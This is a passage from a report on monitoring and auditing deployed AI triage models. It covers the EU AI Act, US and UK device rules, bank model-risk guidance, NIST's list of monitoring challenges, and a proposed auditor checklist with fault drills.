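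The software should log every case that someone opens out of order and ask for a short reason. One person can distort the counts. At Mayo, a sudden jump in recorded interactions with one algorithm came from a single new user who had clicked on the wrong results. Counting separately for each role also helps, because a senior specialist who overrides most of the model's decisions and a junior doctor who accepts nearly all of them may point to different problems.

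## What rules require and what evidence an auditor should ask for

Laws and official guidance mostly call for monitoring a triage model after launch, but none of those in the table requires measuring its capture rate.

| Rule | Whose duty | Monitoring between audits | Metrics named | Interval set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developer | Yes | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | User | Yes, following the developer's instructions | None | None |
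| US FDA incident reporting | Developer and hospital | No, only reports of harm and malfunctions | None | Deadlines for each report |
| British device regulations (2024) | Developer | Yes | None | Summary report every one to three years |
| US bank guidance (2011) | User | Yes | Types of test, but no set metric | Review at least once a year |

An organisation could comply with any of these and still miss a year of slow decline.

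### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. This monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risk. Manufacturers that already have a monitoring plan under medical device law can add to it instead of writing a second one.

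The European Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Until then, each provider decides what a good plan contains.

The amendment also postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so a bank's queue of fraud alerts is probably not covered. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

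The start date of Article 72 itself is less clear. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, therefore lists the monitoring duty as in force for Annex I products since 2 August 2026 (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*). But the postponed parts include the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), says medical AI has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk obligations. A hospital's vendor may not yet have an Article 72 plan, but the hospital can ask for the plan that device law requires.

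Many systems will stay outside the Act for longer, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is sold. A triage tool that a hospital buys in 2029 could therefore be exempt if the vendor first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

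Article 26, which is in the postponed part of the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use when monitoring the system and inform the provider of problems. If those instructions don't mention low-ranked cases, the Act does not clearly require the hospital to review any.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That six-month minimum is shorter than the usual time between audits. A department with yearly audits should keep its logs for at least 18 months, to allow for late labels.

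Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Because switching off a triage model can do more harm than the fault itself, a hospital should agree with its lawyers in advance which protective measures, such as putting one scanner's cases on a separate list, would count as suspension.

The rules for medical AI may soon change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying device law.

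### Device rules in the US and Britain

Once a device is on the US market, the FDA relies largely on incident reports, which rarely reveal down-ranking. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries. The agency can demand more for particular devices, but it has no general rule requiring hospitals or vendors to track a triage model's sensitivity.

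In 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time, and took comments until 1 December (FDA, 2025). *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists the topics, including which metrics to use, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response. In October 2026, Stanford scholars answered a further FDA request, about generative AI devices. Neither request creates a duty to monitor, but the questions in the first show how much the agency had yet to settle.

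Britain's written rules go further than those of the US. Regulations made in 2024 and in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system, based on a written plan, for each device on the market in Great Britain. Manufacturers must also summarise the results every one to three years, depending on the device's risk class. Because the regulations cover every kind of medical device, from bandages to software, they don't specify a metric for ranking. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to do their own monitoring, but this advice is not legally binding.

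### Bank guidance puts the user in charge

In their 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), US bank regulators asked banks to monitor their models continually, compare predictions with actual outcomes, and review each model at least once a year. They expected banks to do the same for models bought from a vendor, using the bank's own results. Regulators can revise such guidance, so a bank should check which version currently applies to it.

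The guidance is a useful precedent for hospitals because it made the organisation that acts on a model's output responsible for knowing whether the output is right. But comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't help with fraud that nobody discovers.

### NIST's list of unsolved problems

In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report describes what practitioners find difficult and does not prescribe what to do. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each category to a triage queue.

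| Category | NIST's question | Example from triage |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The capture rate |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Cases that never get a score |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high quality? | How carefully staff read low-ranked cases |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Referral letters worded to move a patient up |
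| Compliance | Does it follow rules and directives? | Whether the logs go back far enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | One group of patients waiting longer in many hospitals |

Most of the problems related to drift are in the first category. Participants wanted to know how to establish a baseline and how far performance can move before somebody acts. Rao and colleagues also list drift detection, the shortage of reliable labels and tracking a system over long periods as barriers. Some questions were more basic, such as who should do the monitoring, how often, and how it differs from an audit. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

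These views come from notes on what people who chose to attend said, so they can't show how common each problem is. The report also concentrates on generative AI, where even deciding whether an output is correct can be hard. The shortage of labels is just as serious for triage models, but setting baselines and thresholds is a much smaller problem, because a critical case is either above the capacity line or below it, and statisticians have used control charts on such data for decades.

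### How organisations oversee models in practice

Hospitals seem to do far more periodic checking than continuous monitoring. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, based on the experience of a group of health systems, reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most are not yet staffed or funded to monitor comprehensively. It recommends, at minimum, a set schedule, named metrics in an agreed format, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using a tool. These recommendations are more specific than anything in the AI Act, but IHI does not suggest threshold values. El Arab and colleagues likewise do not specify which metrics should trigger action when labels are late or sparse.

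IHI also describes a heart failure readmission model that passed the usual AUC test. An oversight committee then checked how often its high-risk flags were right and found that most were wrong. The committee was right to check, but an auditor shouldn't apply the same standard to a triage queue. In the running example, only 90 of the 1,000 cases above the line are critical, so 91% of the promoted cases are false alarms. This is acceptable because the department has the capacity to read all 1,000.

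Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may have arrangements that its published study leaves out. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, the result would be compatible with formal oversight in up to 22% of all deployments.

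The finding can be true even though 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring in the US government survey. One analyst's check after launch would count in the survey but would not be continuing oversight by clinicians. An auditor therefore learns little from a hospital's statement that it monitors its AI, and should ask for the monitoring records.

### Who should pay, and can small hospitals do it?

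Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. They developed a monitoring method, so they are not neutral, but their case is good. A vendor knows when it has changed the model. It can also pool its customers' data and build one monitoring system for all of them, while each hospital would otherwise have to pay for its own.

The opposing view is that only the hospital can judge whether a model works for its patients. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the institution keep its own record of the deployed version, independent of the vendor's. The hospital also has the labels, and the vendor may not receive them. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for collecting performance data but says only that deployers "may" supply it, so a vendor could be required to monitor a model with no way to learn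 about missed clots. Rao and colleagues note that privacy promises and data protection law can also prevent hospitals from sharing this data.

Neither vendors nor hospitals have a strong incentive to look for problems. Participants in the NIST workshops said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. Owens and colleagues suggested that hospitals may also prefer not to know about problems. This is a reason to split the monitoring work so that each side can check the other.

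Staff time is a smaller obstacle to routine monitoring at small hospitals than it might seem. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a month, a tenth of the running example, and a language model marks about 20 reports a month as possibly critical. A clinician who spends two minutes on each needs 40 minutes. Two short dashboard checks a week, of the length that Mayo Clinic reported, bring the total to between 1.5 and just over 2 hours a month. Initial setup and any investigations are extra, and they can take much longer and require skills that the hospital may not have.

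The greater obstacle is that 10 critical cases a month are too few for a control chart to reliably detect a slow decline within a year. It is probably most sensible for the vendor to pay for tests of each new version and for charts that pool results from all its customers, while each hospital labels its own cases and monitors its own scanners. A small hospital can ask for this arrangement in its purchase contract, ideally together with other hospitals, because it has little bargaining power alone.

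### A checklist for judging a monitoring programme

El Arab and colleagues offer a list of governance questions but describe it as illustrative and not validated. The checklist here is also a proposal, and nobody has tested whether programmes that pass it detect more faults.

| What to look for | Document that proves it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of critical cases | A policy signed before monitoring began, with the longest tolerable wait for each condition | Ask two clinicians to label the same ten borderline cases |
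| Capture rate with intervals | Monthly reports with counts, 95% intervals and the share of cases labelled above and below the line | Recalculate one month from the raw records |
| Samples of low-ranked cases | The sampling plan, with selection probabilities, and the reviewers' forms | Check how many misses a sample of that size could have overlooked |
| Alert log with outcomes | The cause, action, decision-maker and dates for every alert | Redraw the charts and look for alarms missing from the log |
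| Drill with a deliberate fault | A record of the fault, who knew about it and when staff detected it | Repeat the drill with a smaller fault |
| Change log | Dated versions of the model, scanners and thresholds | Compare it with the versions stored in ten image files |
| Somebody with authority to act | The names of the owner and deputy, their powers and the escalation route | Ask what the owner did after the last alert |
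| Records that last until the audit | The retention settings of every system involved | Retrieve a score from the first week after the last audit |

An auditor should first ask for the definition of a critical case, because the other figures depend on it. The auditor should reject a definition that refers to the model's own score, and should also ask for earlier versions. If the department narrowed the definition shortly after an alert, the capture rate may have improved only because the definition changed.

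*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide for healthcare facilities, adds that the people responsible need the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. An auditor can ask them to show that they can do so on a test copy.

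An empty alert log can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the alert limits the department chose. If it accepted one false alarm every 24 months on average, a stable model will go a year without alerts about 61% of the time. If it accepted one every three months, the chance of such a year is only 2%. If the log is empty despite those tighter limits, the auditor should check whether the charts are still receiving data and whether anyone has deleted alerts.

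The drill is the most convincing item because it tests the software and the staff together. It should use a copy of the department's records so that no real patient loses a place in the queue. The auditor could, for instance, take a month of data from the running example and move 20 of the 90 captured critical cases below the capacity line. That would bring the month's misses to 30, which would add about 8 to the CUSUM. The limit is 5, so the alarm should go off on that month's data. The auditor then records how long staff take to open the alert, find the altered cases and propose a way to protect them. The staff on duty should not know the date or the fault in advance, but a senior clinician has to know so that nobody acts on invented results.

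Detecting a large, sudden fault doesn't show that a department can detect slow decline. The auditor should also replay a year of records with one extra miss in the first month, two in the second and so on, and compare the month in which the alarm occurs with the department's own target. Another run with a constant 13 misses a month instead of 10 would probably fail, because the chart could easily take a year to react to so small a change. The drill report should include that failure so that managers know what size of fault their monitoring can't be expected to find before the next audit.
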